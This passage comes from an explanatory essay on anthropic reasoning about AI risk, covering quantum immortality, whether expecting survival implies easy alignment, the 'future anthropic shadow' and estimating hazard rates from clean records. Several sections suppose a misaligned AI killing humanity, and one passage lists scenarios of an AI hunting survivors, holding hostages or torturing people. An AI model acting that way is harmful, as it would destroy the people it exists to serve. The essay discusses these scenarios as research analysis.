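where λ is how often an expansion starts in a typical galaxy, and k depends on its speed and on when the first ones could begin. If the earliest began 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang and spread at a tenth of the speed of light, half the universe would be full by now if only one galaxy in a million had ever started one. Near the speed of light, one in a billion would be enough. Going from half full to 99.9% full takes only ten times as many.

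Kipping says that under SSA, our existence is little evidence that such expansions almost never happen. Even in a universe that is 99.9% full, all the observers live in the remaining gaps, so it is no surprise that we live in one.

The answer is different under SIA. Kipping assumes that observers arise in proportion to λ, because the conditions that produce more civilizations also produce more expansions. The number of observers today is then proportional to λe^(−kλ), which is largest when kλ is 1 and about 63% of the universe is full. Without destructive expansion, SIA would lead us to expect a crowded universe, so Kipping thinks it tacitly supports destructive expansion as an explanation for the silence. He adds that other explanations are possible and that his model leaves out the far future.

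This looks like the opposite of Grace's conclusion, but Kipping effectively holds fixed the share of civilizations that start an expansion. Call that share s, and let c be the rate at which civilizations arise, so that λ is c × s. The number of observers is then proportional to

c × e^(−kcs)

For any given c, this is larger when s is smaller. If c takes the value that produces the most observers, there are 100 times as many observers when one civilization in 1,000 starts an expansion as when one in ten does. SIA can therefore support the idea that destructive expansion happens somewhere while making it unlikely that our civilization will start one.

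Kipping's model doesn't distinguish between aligned and misaligned AI either. An aligned AI that gave every planet to its makers' descendants would prevent new alien observers from evolving just as effectively as a misaligned one. If aligned AI left living planets alone and misaligned AI did not, more observers like us would exist where alignment was easy, so the result would favour easy alignment under SIA. But aligned AI would also have to spread quietly, or we should be able to see it.

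## Whether many-worlds physics makes survival certain

In the calculations so far, humanity either survives a danger or doesn't. According to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, both happen, each in its own branch of reality. If quantum immortality is true, we were certain to find ourselves alive however dangerous the world was, so we can learn nothing about the danger from having survived.

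### Branches and their weights

Quantum mechanics describes a physical system by its quantum state, from which physicists calculate the chance of each possible measurement result. Take a radioactive nucleus with a half-life of one hour, which means that it has an even chance of decaying in any given hour. After a while its state is a sum of two parts:

state = a × (intact) + b × (decayed)

The numbers a and b are called amplitudes. Under the Born rule, squaring their sizes gives the chances. After one hour, |a|² and |b|² are both 1/2, and after two hours they are 1/4 and 3/4.

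The amplitudes don't just express our ignorance of which condition the nucleus is really in, as Wallace (2026) explains in *The Case for the Everett Multiverse*. When a beam of carbon atoms meets a barrier with two slits, the chance that an atom lands at a particular spot is not the sum of its chances of getting there through each slit. The two parts of the atom's state, one for each slit, can reinforce each other or cancel out, so both seem to be real.

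But anyone who checks the nucleus sees only one result. In the traditional textbook account, the state "collapses" to that result. In 1957 the physicist Hugh Everett proposed that it never collapses. In his account, the sum comes to include the person who checks. One part contains an intact nucleus and a person who sees that it is intact, and the other contains a decayed nucleus and a person who sees that it has decayed. Contact with their surroundings soon stops the two parts from affecting each other, and each is then a separate branch.

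A branch's weight is the squared size of its amplitude. When a branch splits, the new branches share its weight, so the total stays at 1. Most supporters of many-worlds treat weight as probability. Papineau (2004) even argues in *David Lewis and Schrödinger's Cat* that many-worlds accounts for probability better than orthodox physics does.

Adlam and Barandes disagree in *Against Many Worlds* (2026). They argue that if 43 of the 100 marbles in a jar are red, 43% is only a fraction, and it becomes a probability when somebody picks a marble at random. In many-worlds, nobody picks a branch. They conclude that the interpretation can't account for the Born rule and therefore fails, in which case it can't make anyone immortal.

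### The thought experiment

The physicist Euan Squires described this thought experiment in a 1986 book, and the best-known version is in Tegmark (1997), *The Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics*. A device measures a quantum particle. One result kills the observer instantly, and the other only makes a click. Each result has a weight of 1/2. After the measurement, the observer perceives anything in only one branch, so Tegmark reasons that she should be certain of hearing the click.

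After ten clicks, she would reject collapse with 99.9% confidence, since under collapse she had only a 1 in 1,024 chance of surviving that long. But she could never convince anyone else. In branches that make up 1,023/1,024 of the total weight, her assistant has seen her die.

Quantum immortality extends this reasoning to every danger. The philosopher David Lewis argued in a 2001 lecture, printed in 2004, that theories without collapse imply that people should never expect to die. He found this horrifying because, as *Why We Shouldn't Pity Schrödinger's Kitty* (2019) summarizes his worry, we would go on forever, crippled, lonely and deathly ill. According to Papineau, in *Why you don't want to get in the box with Schrödinger's cat*, Lewis took this as a reason to wish the theory false, which is not evidence that it is false.

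This is only a thought experiment, and it gives nobody a reason to harm themselves. Even Turchin (2018), who defends the idea in *Forever and Again*, opens by calling it one of the strongest arguments against suicide. He urges anyone considering suicide to seek professional help. A doctor or a crisis line can offer that help straight away.

### What the argument needs

Even on Tegmark's reasoning, three conditions have to hold.

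First, a quantum event has to decide the outcome. If a danger is already practically certain to kill someone, that person dies in nearly all future branches, measured by weight.

The argument also requires death to come before the observer can experience anything after the split. Otherwise there is a time when one version of the observer is doomed and the other is safe, and neither knows which one they are. Each should then put the chance of being safe at 50%. *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* (2025), which is sympathetic to the idea, therefore focuses on vacuum decay, which nobody could see coming.

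The last condition is that survival is all or nothing. Tegmark himself doesn't think the argument makes people immortal, because ordinary dying is gradual. *Many-Worlds Interpretations Can Not Imply 'Quantum Immortality'* (Mallah, 2009) quotes a reply in which Tegmark says he expects his own awareness to fade as his brain cells fail.

Death by AI would not meet these conditions. An AI would presumably carry out a plan it had computed, and engineers design computers to give the same output in nearly every branch. Killing everyone would probably take long enough for many people to realize what was happening. Some people might also survive, injured or under the AI's control.

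Turchin thinks ordinary causes of death are just more complicated versions of the thought experiment, because some branch will always contain a survivor. But he accepts that slow deaths make survival with injuries more likely. So even someone who fully agreed with him would have good reason to fear a misaligned AI.

### Should the observer expect to survive?

The best case that many-worlds physics makes survival certain separates the question of what will happen from the question of which futures the observer should expect to find herself in. *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* accepts that branch weights correctly answer the first question, but holds that only branches containing her are relevant to the second. The paper compares the second question to asking what kind of home one could give a child if one had one, since futures without a child don't affect the answer.

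The case also depends on what makes someone the same person over time. Turchin says it holds only if a person regards the survival of an exact copy as their own survival. He compares this to a machine that scans a traveller, destroys the original and builds a copy on Mars. Someone who would use the machine has less reason to object to quantum immortality. Turchin doesn't claim to know which view of identity is right, and suggests a probability of about 50% that some form of quantum immortality is true.

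Papineau replies that a person deciding whether to take a risk should weigh all the branches, including those where they are dead. An outcome with no experiences in it is still worse than one where they go on living. If outcomes that nobody experiences didn't count, people who believe in a single world could also ignore the risk of death, and hardly anyone thinks they can.

He also identifies an arithmetic mistake, which he calls "premature renormalization". A survivor can be 100% sure of having survived once the danger is over, but that doesn't mean they should have been 100% sure beforehand, when the branches where they would die had half the weight.

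Mallah reaches the same conclusion by calculating how much of the observer's consciousness remains. He calls the amount of consciousness in a set of branches its "measure" and takes it to be proportional to the branches' weight. If the observer starts with a measure of 1, she has 1/2 after one round and 1/1,024 after ten. The surviving branch doesn't gain what the other loses, since nothing that happens in one branch affects the other. Mallah says each round is, for practical purposes, a 50% chance of death.

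He compares many-worlds to an enormous universe that has no quantum branching but contains many planets with people exactly like you. If they all face the same danger and half of them die, the deaths don't make the other half any better off. Nobody would tell one of these people beforehand that they were safe because a duplicate somewhere would live.

Mallah also argues from our ages. If people lived 80 ordinary years followed by eight million more, and every year counted equally, the chance of finding yourself in the first 80 would be about 1 in 100,000. Yet we all find ourselves at ordinary ages, which is what we should expect if measure shrinks as people die in more and more branches. Tegmark conceded that if the argument for immortality were flawless, he should expect to be the oldest person on the planet.

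This argument is weaker than the one from falling measure because it depends on a random draw from all the moments of your life, while the loss of measure in each round doesn't depend on any such draw. The doomsday argument also depends on a random draw, and someone who accepts SIA can reject both arguments in the same way.

### The price of saying no

*The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* accepts that a believer in many-worlds can reject quantum immortality, but argues that doing so has drawbacks. It targets "austere" supporters of many-worlds, such as David Wallace and the physicist Sean Carroll, who want to add as little as possible to the physics.

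One way to reject the claim that an observer is certain to survive is to say that two people with identical histories already existed before the split, and that she was one of them without knowing which. She could then give herself a 50% chance of being the one who dies. But this requires a hidden fact about who she is, beyond anything physical or psychological, and the austere supporters don't believe in such facts.

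The other way is to hold that rationality requires everyone to care about all future branches, including those they are not in. This adds an objective fact about values to a theory that was attractive because it was simple. According to the paper, without one of these additions there may be no fact about what the observer should expect.

The second drawback looks avoidable for most people. Mallah agrees that no choice of values is correct for everyone, but says the believers he has talked to want more measure. Someone who wants to be alive in as much of the future as possible has a reason to avoid danger, whether or not rationality requires everyone to share that wish.

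### Sixty half-lives

Suppose an observer is trapped beside a device that will kill them instantly if a certain nucleus decays. Sixty half-lives later, they are still alive. If the device works, the chance of this was 2⁻⁶⁰, or about one in 1.15 × 10¹⁸, but if it is broken, they were certain to live. Before the danger began, everyone agreed that the chance that the device was broken was one in a million.

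| Who is reasoning | Chance of survival if the device works | Chance if it is broken | Resulting odds on "broken" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A physicist outside | 2⁻⁶⁰ | 1 | 1.15 trillion to 1 |
| The survivor, treating weight as probability | 2⁻⁶⁰ | 1 | 1.15 trillion to 1 |
| The survivor, counting only branches with a survivor | 1 | 1 | 1 to a million |

The two could test this safely by disconnecting the device and attaching a fresh nucleus to a bell. The physicist would expect the bell to stay silent. A survivor who reasons as in the last row would give it about an even chance of ringing within one half-life.

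The physicist has the better argument. If a million laboratories each had such a device and one device was broken, an inspector who visited them all after sixty half-lives would almost certainly find one living person, next to the broken device. The other 999,999 laboratories also contain survivors in some branches, but those survivors together have less than a trillionth of the weight of the one beside the broken device. The survivor has to ignore this difference in weight to reach the odds in the last row.

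This is the anthropic shadow again, with branches in place of many Earths. Many-worlds gives no new reason to count only survivors.

*The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* tells a story with the same structure. Humanity comes to depend on a new kind of fusion reactor. After the reactors have run for over twenty years, an extremely successful theory of physics implies that they should have triggered vacuum decay within about five minutes. After much debate, people conclude that the theory is right and that they are alive because of quantum immortality. Most eventually stop worrying. According to the paper, this suggests that expecting survival fits human psychology better than constant terror does.

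But twenty years contain about 2.1 million five-minute periods. Even if each period carried only a 50% chance of destruction, the probability of surviving them all would be about 1 in 10⁶³³⁰⁰⁰. Surviving against those odds would persuade anyone that the theory was wrong, however sure of it they had been and even if they had no better theory. The survivors' calm is also a poor guide to whether anyone should have built the reactors, because, as the paper acknowledges, if the theory is right, the vast majority of these people's successors are dead and have no preferences at all.

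### Is survival evidence for many-worlds?

Suppose tests show that the trapped observer's device was working all along. Tegmark's reasoning would make the observer's survival 2⁶⁰ times as probable with many-worlds as with collapse, but only from the survivor's point of view. For the physicist, the probability of seeing the observer survive is 2⁻⁶⁰ under either theory, so the likelihood ratio is 1. The two would disagree even after telling each other everything they knew, like the prisoner and the reporter after the firing squad.

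Mallah thinks the survivor should agree with the physicist. In his example there are 10 billion people, of whom 200 face an even chance of death and about 100 survive. The chance of being one of those survivors is about 100 in 10 billion, whether there is one world or many. He makes an exception for someone who is the only observer ever to exist. If that person survived many rounds and then lived a long time, their survival would be evidence for many-worlds, because in a single world there would probably be nobody left.

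Papineau argues that the survivor has learned "I survived", not just that somebody did, and that many-worlds doesn't make this any more likely. *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* says that this argument also requires a hidden fact about identity, since after the danger "I" can only refer to the survivor. It also objects that, if Papineau is right, the existence of many universes can't explain the fine-tuning of the physical constants, because other universes don't make it any more likely that this one permits life. Yet Papineau, Carroll and Wallace have all shown some sympathy for such explanations.

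Mallah's way of counting may avoid both problems. It uses only the share of people who survive, so it needs no hidden facts about who anyone is. It is also compatible with the explanation of fine-tuning, because a single universe with random constants would probably contain no observers at all, whereas the world in his example has many other people in it whatever happens to the 200.

Baxter (2026), in *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?*, applies similar reasoning to the existence of life. Suppose that only one in a billion possible histories of the universe contains life. Life would then have a one-in-a-billion chance of existing if a single history happens, but would be certain to exist somewhere if they all happen. Its existence would therefore favour many histories by a billion to one. Baxter stresses that the argument works only if life is that rare, and nobody knows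 whether it is. A large enough universe with a single history might also give life enough chances to begin.

The most serious objection to the many-worlds version, according to Baxter, is that the branches with life would have a combined weight of only one in a billion. If their mere existence counts in favour of many-worlds, so could any freak result, because some branch contains it. Baxter answers that weight determines what a typical observer should expect to see, whereas the argument is about why there are any observers at all. This reply depends on treating the existence of observers as evidence instead of taking it for granted.

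The argument doesn't carry over easily to the survival of humanity, since there were billions of observers before anyone built a capable AI. Even if it did, humanity's survival to December 2026 could favour many-worlds by at most 1.01 to 1, because on the earlier figures humanity had at least a 99% chance of surviving that long.

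## Whether expecting to survive is a reason to expect easy alignment

Suppose someone accepts quantum immortality despite these objections and is sure of being alive in twenty years. They also think humanity will survive AI only if alignment is easy or people are extraordinarily lucky, and easy alignment seems less far-fetched than such luck. Can they conclude today that alignment is probably easy?

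Miller and Turchin raised this puzzle in a forum post in 2024. In the journal version, Turchin and Miller consider a person who expects both AI doom and their own survival, and ask what that person should believe will probably keep them alive.

### A digit of π and seven coins

In Miller's thought experiment, a person who doesn't know the tenth digit of π guesses it at bedtime. During the night, quantum events determine how seven coins land. The person lives if the guess was right or if all seven coins land heads, and otherwise dies without waking. The guess has a 1 in 10 chance of being right, and the coins have a 1 in 128 chance of all landing heads.

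The digit stands for the difficulty of alignment, which is already fixed but unknown, and the coins stand for luck. In the AI version, there is a 10% chance that alignment is easy, in which case everyone lives. If it is hard, humanity still has a 1 in 128 chance of surviving.

Imagine 1,280 people who each spend such a night, with a new digit to guess each time. About 128 of them guess right, and all of those wake up. Of the 1,152 who guess wrong, about nine wake up. So about 128 of the 137 survivors, or 93.4%, guessed right. A commenter under the post notes that anyone could check both figures. Checking everyone's guess at bedtime shows that 10% are right, and checking only the guesses of those who woke shows that 93.4% are.

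This is the ordinary calculation for learning from survival. A puzzle arises if the sleeper is certain at bedtime that they will wake up. They know that in the morning they will be 93.4% sure the guess is right, so it seems they might as well be 93.4% sure already. They would then have learned a digit of π just by believing in quantum immortality, which Miller and Turchin agree looks nonsensical.

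### Which survivor you should expect to be

A believer in quantum immortality, however, expects to wake up even if the guess is wrong, in the branch where all the coins land heads. The guess is wrong nine times out of ten. On this view, waking is certain whether the guess is right or wrong, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the sleeper should still be only 10% sure of the guess on waking.

Turchin traces the disagreement to two views of personal identity. On the state-based view, you are anyone whose mind is in the same state as yours, so you should think of yourself as a random pick from everyone who wakes up with your memories. On the path-based view, you are whoever continues your particular history, so you should follow each path through the night and ask what happens to you along it.

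The two views also differ if a machine copies you, then copies the copy, and so on ten times. On the path-based view, you have an even chance of continuing as the new copy at each step, so your chance of becoming the last copy is 1 in 1,024. On the state-based view, you are equally likely to be any of the 11 versions of you, whatever order they were made in, so your chance of being the last copy is 1 in 11.

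Turchin thinks both views have a problem. The state-based view seems to let people predict digits of π. The path-based view makes your chances depend on something that nobody could discover by examining all the copies as they are now. A commenter doesn't see why the second is a problem, since the same is true of balls in bags. Suppose you have a ball and an indistinguishable copy of it. You put one of them, chosen at random, in the first bag and the other in a second bag with 999 more copies. The ball in the first bag has a 50% chance of being the original, and a random ball from the second has a 1 in 2,000 chance. You need to know how the bags were filled to work that out, but there is nothing strange about that.

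Turchin says that quantum immortality based on many-worlds is path-based. The state-based view fits a wider idea that Turchin calls "multiverse immortality", in which a person lives on through copies in a very large universe, whether or not quantum branching produced those copies.

One commenter takes the path-based view further, arguing that quantum immortality wouldn't affect the coins, because the coins don't kill anyone. It would apply only at the point where the sleeper would otherwise die, by making the attempt to kill them fail. The sleeper should then mostly expect to wake up after a failed attempt, perhaps badly hurt, and face another.

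| How the sleeper reasons about waking | Guess was right | Guess was wrong, all heads | Guess was wrong, killing failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a random survivor | 93.4% | 6.6% | about 0% |
| Along each path, with the coins guaranteed to save them | 10% | 90% | about 0% |
| Along each path, with rescue only at the moment of death | 10% | 0.7% | 89.3% |

Neither path-based row gives a believer any reason to think the guess was right. In the AI version, someone who starts out 90% sure that alignment is hard should expect their survival to be due to luck or a failed attempt to kill them.

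### Treating survival as already known

Miller and Turchin see three ways out. The first is to stop estimating the causes of your survival, or to ignore quantum immortality altogether. They dislike this because it leaves a believer unable to plan their investments or reputation for the future they expect to see. The second is to accept that you can predict digits of π. The third is to accept that events which will help you survive may already be happening, and they take this seriously mainly because they find the other two so unsatisfactory.

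It is easy to show that this reasoning can't predict digits of π. If ten friends who believe in quantum immortality each guess a different value for the same digit at bedtime and reason this way, each will be 93.4% sure of being right, but nine will be wrong. They will find this out if they bet on their guesses and look up the answer before going to sleep.

But the sleeper doesn't have to give up on probability either. At bedtime, the probability of a right guess has to be the average of what it would be if they wake and what it would be if they don't, weighted by how likely each is:

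P(right) = P(right | wake) × P(wake) + P(right | don't wake) × P(don't wake)

0.10 = 0.934 × 0.107 + 0 × 0.893

To be 93.4% sure at bedtime that the guess is right, the sleeper has to replace the 0.107 chance of waking with 1 while keeping the 0.934 chance that the guess is right given waking. That is inconsistent, because waking is good evidence of a right guess only if people who guess wrong nearly always die. If waking is certain after either guess, it is no evidence about the guess, so the 0.934 becomes 0.10 and the answer is 10% again.

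The journal article's call to go beyond simple Bayesian reasoning therefore looks unnecessary. Believers only need to use the same chance of survival throughout. They can still say, "If I survive, alignment was probably easy." The ordinary calculation already supports this, giving easy alignment a 93.4% probability if they survive, but that doesn't make easy alignment any more likely today, because nobody has survived the danger yet.

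Another commenter tries to do without anthropic reasoning. They compare believing in quantum immortality to asking a genie whether you will become immortal and hearing "yes". You would then consider anything that would help you live that long more likely.

This would be right for a genie who can see the future. Such a genie would say "no" to nearly everyone who guessed the wrong digit, so a "yes" would be strong evidence that the guess was right. But quantum immortality implies a "yes" for every sleeper, whatever they guessed, so that "yes" is no evidence about the guess. Someone who treats it as the genie's answer has assumed that they are among those who will live, which is what they were trying to estimate.

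The same step would settle many other questions in our favour. Turchin discusses two theories of ageing. In the first, ageing is a biological program that doctors might be able to switch off, and in the second it is many kinds of damage that they would have to treat separately. Someone sure of living for 10,000 years should apparently favour the first. Turchin follows this reasoning to what he calls "transcendental advantage", in which every unknown fact about the world turns out to help you survive. Most people would take that conclusion as a sign of a mistake earlier in the reasoning.

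### Alignment is equally hard in every branch

In January 2025, embee asked in *embee's shortform* whether other forum users also felt that humanity had probably messed up alignment but would survive "for weird anthropic reasons". One reply distinguished two possible reasons for survival: a war that stops AI development, and alignment being easy. Such a war happens in some branches and not in others, so survivors may disproportionately find themselves in branches that had one. But the difficulty of alignment, like the tenth digit of π, is the same in every branch, so if alignment is hard, no survivors are in a branch where it is easy.

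There is one exception to this reply. The AI designs people discover depend on how history goes, and some designs may be easier to align than others. A believer in quantum immortality could therefore expect to find themselves in a branch where engineers came across one of the easier designs, but that would still be luck.

People can still learn about a fixed fact by actually surviving. The sleeper who wakes can reasonably become more confident in the guess about π, since waking was much more likely if the guess was right. But the sleeper can't use the existence of lucky branches to make the guess right in advance.

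Turchin also points out a difference between alignment and π. In a big enough universe, people with exactly your memories are guessing other digits, and some of them guess right. The survivors are therefore a mixture of people who guessed right and people who guessed wrong but got lucky, and a random survivor probably guessed right. Alignment, however, may be equally hard for every civilization, in which case either all survivors needed luck or none did. Someone who thinks of themselves as a random survivor then learns nothing from surviving, and the 93.4% falls back to 10%.

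To avoid this, a believer would have to give more weight to universes that contain more survivors, in the spirit of the self-indication assumption (SIA). But SIA doesn't favour easy alignment for people who live before the danger. A universe where alignment is hard has just as many of these people as one where it is easy, so once you take into account that you are one of them, SIA gives easy alignment a probability of 10%. The self-sampling assumption (SSA) gives a lower probability if everyone is in the reference class. Suppose there are very many Earths, and each would have as many people after the danger as before it if everyone survived. Living before the danger then lowers the probability of easy alignment from 10% to 5.3%, for the same reason that the doomsday argument predicts an early end.

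### The future anthropic shadow

The third way out concerns luck rather than the difficulty of alignment. Miller and Turchin use "future anthropic shadow" to mean that you can already see signs of whatever will save you from a coming catastrophe. The original term, "anthropic shadow", referred to underestimating past dangers.

For AI, the usual candidate is a shortage of computer chips. Miller and Turchin credit the writer Gwern with suggesting that a war over Taiwan, where the most advanced chips come from, could pause AI development worldwide. They also quote Alexander Kruel, who wrote in 2022 that if AI could cause extinction but needed a lot of computing power, you would be more likely to find yourself in a history where computing was expensive. Kruel's examples were cryptocurrency miners buying up graphics chips, a pandemic disrupting supply chains, and a war between the United States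 and China that destroys chip factories.

In a May 2025 essay, Karlin developed this into a forecast. If human-level AI is near and dangerous and alignment is hard, we should take seriously the possibility of a catastrophe by the early 2030s that sets AI back without killing everyone. It could be an AI-linked biological attack that makes the technology taboo, or a war over Taiwan. Karlin guesses that a conventional war would delay human-level AI by perhaps five years and a nuclear war by several decades.

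Karlin also finds possible traces of this selection in the past. In 1968, the future founder of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC brought a colleague from Texas Instruments to Taiwan. The colleague raged about a steak served with soy sauce, and the economy minister told him that imperialists used intellectual property to bully poorer countries. Texas Instruments still opened a plant there a year later. Karlin calls this beginning improbable, but "perhaps programmed under the Anthropic Shadow".

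But the selection hasn't happened yet. If AI is going to kill everyone in 2030, the people in that history are still alive in December 2026 and see the same news as everyone else. Selection could explain Kruel's chip shortages only if AI would already have killed people had the shortages not occurred. Suppose that shortages occurred in 10% of histories, and that everyone survived in all of those and in 99% of the rest. Shortages would then have occurred in 10.1% of the histories with survivors, which is too close to 10% for anyone to notice the difference.

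In the comments on Karlin's post, a user called Ape in the coat calls the idea "literal magic" under a new name, and says nobody would take it seriously if it said the power of the soul protects civilization. Turchin answers that people can already observe one anthropic miracle, since the Earth has stayed habitable for about four billion years even though the Sun's brightness changed. But nobody would be here now if the climate had failed long ago, whereas people can discuss AI today whether or not they survive the next decade.

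Karlin's argument relies on the version of SSA that samples from moments in observers' lives. Histories with a long future contain more of these moments, so Karlin thinks we are more likely to live in such a history. Turchin objects that a five-year delay would add too few moments to matter, and thinks the delay would have to last about 1,000 years at roughly our present level of civilization. A rough count supports him. If the 100 billion people who have lived so far lived an average of 30 years each, they lived three trillion years in total. Five more years with eight billion people would add 40 billion years of life, or about 1.3%, whereas a thousand years would add eight trillion.

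Even a thousand years would not make the argument work, because the doomsday argument also applies here. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), learning how early we are makes long futures less likely.

Turchin suggests avoiding this by selecting whole histories according to how many observers they contain, and then not correcting for where in the history we are. The Sleeping Beauty problem illustrates this. A researcher puts Beauty to sleep on Sunday and flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, the researcher wakes her only on Monday. If it lands tails, the researcher wakes her on Monday and again on Tuesday, and she doesn't remember the first awakening. Since tails leads to two awakenings, some people say she should be two-thirds confident of tails when she wakes, and should return to one half if she then learns that it is Monday. On Turchin's suggestion, she stays at two thirds.

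But the researcher could wait until Monday evening to toss the coin. Beauty would then be two-thirds confident that a fair coin is about to land tails. She would pay 60 cents for a bet that returns a dollar on tails and lose ten cents on average each time, which, as a commenter under Miller and Turchin's post says, is an obvious way to lose all your money.

### What would count against a future shadow

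Someone who doubts these arguments might still want to look for the shadow, but so many observations seem to fit that it is hard to know what to look for. A war, a pandemic or a chip shortage would be a sign of it. Turchin adds that if people are going to survive because alignment is easy, no such coincidence is needed, and they might instead see AI progress slow down or an alignment method work better than expected. He calls this a "logical anthropic shadow", and the two shadows together cover most of what could happen short of extinction.

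One commenter parodies this with "Quantum Fedoralessness", the hypothesis that you only experience branches in which nobody gives you a fedora. If nobody has ever given you one, all your experience so far is consistent with the hypothesis.

embee proposes two tests. One prediction is that humanity will survive. The other is that if we ever find alien civilizations that reached our level of technology, AI will have wiped out most of them. But people who think alignment is easy also predict the first, and nobody can check the second for now.

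A better test would be whether events that hold back AI happen more often than forecasters expect. Karlin quoted a prediction market that gave a 12% chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan by the end of 2025, but no invasion happened. By spring 2026, Orrery's *Will China invade Taiwan by end of 2026?* showed a market price of about 7% for the rest of that year. Nothing has stopped the construction of computing capacity either. In June, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) wrote that companies and governments were set to spend almost $1 trillion on data centers worldwide.

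The shortage of computing power for AI has ordinary causes. In Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?*, an interviewee explains that demand has grown faster than suppliers dared to build. A chipmaker such as TSMC risks bankruptcy if it opens a factory and can't keep it busy, and makers of gas turbines for power plants are wary after a decade of flat sales. We should expect this kind of shortage during an AI boom whether or not anything is protecting us.

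Suppose someone gave the future shadow theory a 10% probability, and thought a major setback to AI by now was 50% likely if the theory was true and 10% likely if it was false. Seeing no such setback should lower their probability for the theory from 10% to 5.8%. Karlin's forecast runs to the early 2030s, so it could still come true. Even then, a war over Taiwan would be only modest evidence for the theory, because many analysts who have never heard of it consider such a war quite possible. Karlin accepts that the theory could be false.

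### Surviving alone

Even if quantum immortality guarantees that you will survive, it doesn't guarantee that anyone else will. In the discussion with embee, Turchin distinguished a world where alignment is easy from one where he is alone on an Earth full of aggressive robots that keep failing to kill him. In October 2025 he returned to the second possibility and listed ways one person might outlive an AI catastrophe.

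Some scenarios involve chance, such as an AI that breaks down before killing the last few people. In others, the AI keeps a person alive on purpose, perhaps for experiments or to bargain with aliens, and it might treat a hostage well or badly. In the worst scenario, the AI keeps many people alive to torture them. Turchin also considers rescue by aliens, merging with the AI, and waking up from a simulation.

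He thinks about half the population might survive the start of such a catastrophe, since you are more likely to be among the survivors if there are many of them. Machines could then quickly reduce their number by hunting them down, while quantum immortality kept him among the last, probably with serious injuries. This prediction assumes path-based identity. On the state-based view, most of the people who share his memories would be in worlds where AI never became a danger, so he would expect to find himself in one of those worlds.

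The possibility of surviving alone also reduces how much a believer could learn from waking up. In the earlier example, alignment has a 10% chance of being easy, and humanity has a 1 in 128 chance of surviving if it is hard. If any particular person also has a 10% chance of surviving when humanity as a whole does not, as a hostage or in the ruins, then someone who knew only that they were alive after the danger should be 51% confident that alignment was easy, instead of 93.4%. They would need to see that everyone else was alive too before returning to 93.4%.

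## Turning years without catastrophe into a rate of danger

The survival chances in the examples so far were assumptions. People who study rare accidents often start instead from a record with no accidents and infer which hazard rates could have produced it.

In the simplest model, the hazard rate is constant, at μ per year. The probability of surviving t years is then

P(surviving t years) = e^(−μt)

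At a rate of 1% a year, for example, the chance of surviving a century is 37%.

### From a clean record to a rate

Surgeons face this problem when no patient has yet died from a new operation. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) remind them that no deaths so far doesn't mean no risk, and recommend the rule of three. Under this rule, after n operations without a death, the risk of death in each operation could still be as high as 3/n, which is 1% after 300 operations.

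The 3 comes from the formula above, because e⁻³ is about 5%. If the risk per operation were 3/n, a surgeon would have a clean record after n operations only about one time in twenty, and less often if the risk were higher. After t years without a catastrophe, the upper limit on the yearly hazard rate is likewise 3/t.

Statisticians call this a 95% limit, but the probability that the true risk is below it depends on what people believed beforehand and needn't be 95%, as Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) show in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*. In their example, radiologists have long used an injected agent that causes a serious reaction in 0.15% of patients. They give a new agent to 167 patients, and nobody reacts. The rule of three allows a risk of up to 1.8%, twelve times that of the old agent, which few doctors would think likely. A doctor who expected the two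 agents to be about equally safe might estimate the risk at 0.022%, with a 95% limit of 0.11%.

Starting from a belief meant to express ignorance doesn't help much, because statisticians disagree about which belief does so. For a record of only ten patients, none of whom had the event being studied, Winkler and colleagues get 95% upper limits on the risk that range from almost zero to 24%, depending on the starting belief.

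The best-known estimate of this kind is Laplace's rule of succession, which starts by treating every chance from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n trials without an event, the rule gives a chance of 1/(n + 2) that it will happen in the next one. If you had seen the sun rise eight days in a row and knew nothing else about it, you would put the chance that it fails to rise tomorrow at 1 in 10.

But the answer depends on how you divide the years into trials. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, imagine two seismologists in a region that has had no earthquake for a decade. One counts the decade as a single trial and gets a 67% chance of another quiet decade, while her assistant counts ten yearly trials and gets 52%. Sevilla and Erdil recommend a formula that gives the same answer however you divide the time. After T years without an event, the chance of t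 more years without one is T/(T + t), so the chance of another T years is 50%.

### Two hundred thousand years of survival

These methods are most useful when the record is long and the danger hasn't changed much. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) use the age of our species to put an upper limit on the risk of extinction from asteroids, volcanoes and every other natural danger, including those nobody has identified.

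Homo sapiens is at least 200,000 years old. If the yearly rate of extinction were 7 × 10⁻⁵, or about 1 in 14,000, the chance of lasting that long would be about one in a million. At a rate of 10⁻⁸, or 1 in 100 million, it would be 99.8%. Our survival therefore favours a rate of 1 in 100 million over 1 in 14,000 by about a million to one, but over 1 in 87,000 by only about ten to one.

They also check these limits against other species. By the estimates they collect, mammal species die out at a rate of less than two per million years, and Homo erectus lasted over 1.7 million years. Both figures fit a low rate, and neither depends on our survival.

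Snyder-Beattie and colleagues worry about selection, because only a species with science can date its own fossils. If science takes a long time to develop, any species that has it will have a long past. To correct for this, they take it as given that humanity lasted long enough to develop science, and ask what more can be learned from the length of the record.

The correction is small if science can arise by chance at any time. Suppose a species typically dies out after 1,000 years and would typically need a million to develop science. The rare species that succeed do so unusually early, after only about 1,000 years, so a past of 200,000 years is still strong evidence against such a high extinction rate. In this model, the correction always raises the limits by less than a factor of two.

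The result changes much more if science always takes the same time to develop. If that time were 195,000 years, only the last 5,000 years would count as evidence, and a ratio of a million to one would shrink to about 1.4 to 1. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find such a fixed schedule implausible. Art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before modern behaviour became widespread in Europe, so human development could apparently have gone faster.

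Thomas objects that no correction is needed even if the schedule is rigid. At a high extinction rate, humanity would probably have died out before it developed science. Taking it as given that this didn't happen throws away the best evidence for a low rate. What we know is that humanity has survived for t years and has developed science by now. The probability of both is

F × e^(−μt)

where F is the chance that a species this old has developed science. F doesn't depend on the rate of natural extinction, so it cancels when we compare two rates, just as the silence of Jacob's dog did. The ratio is still a million to one.

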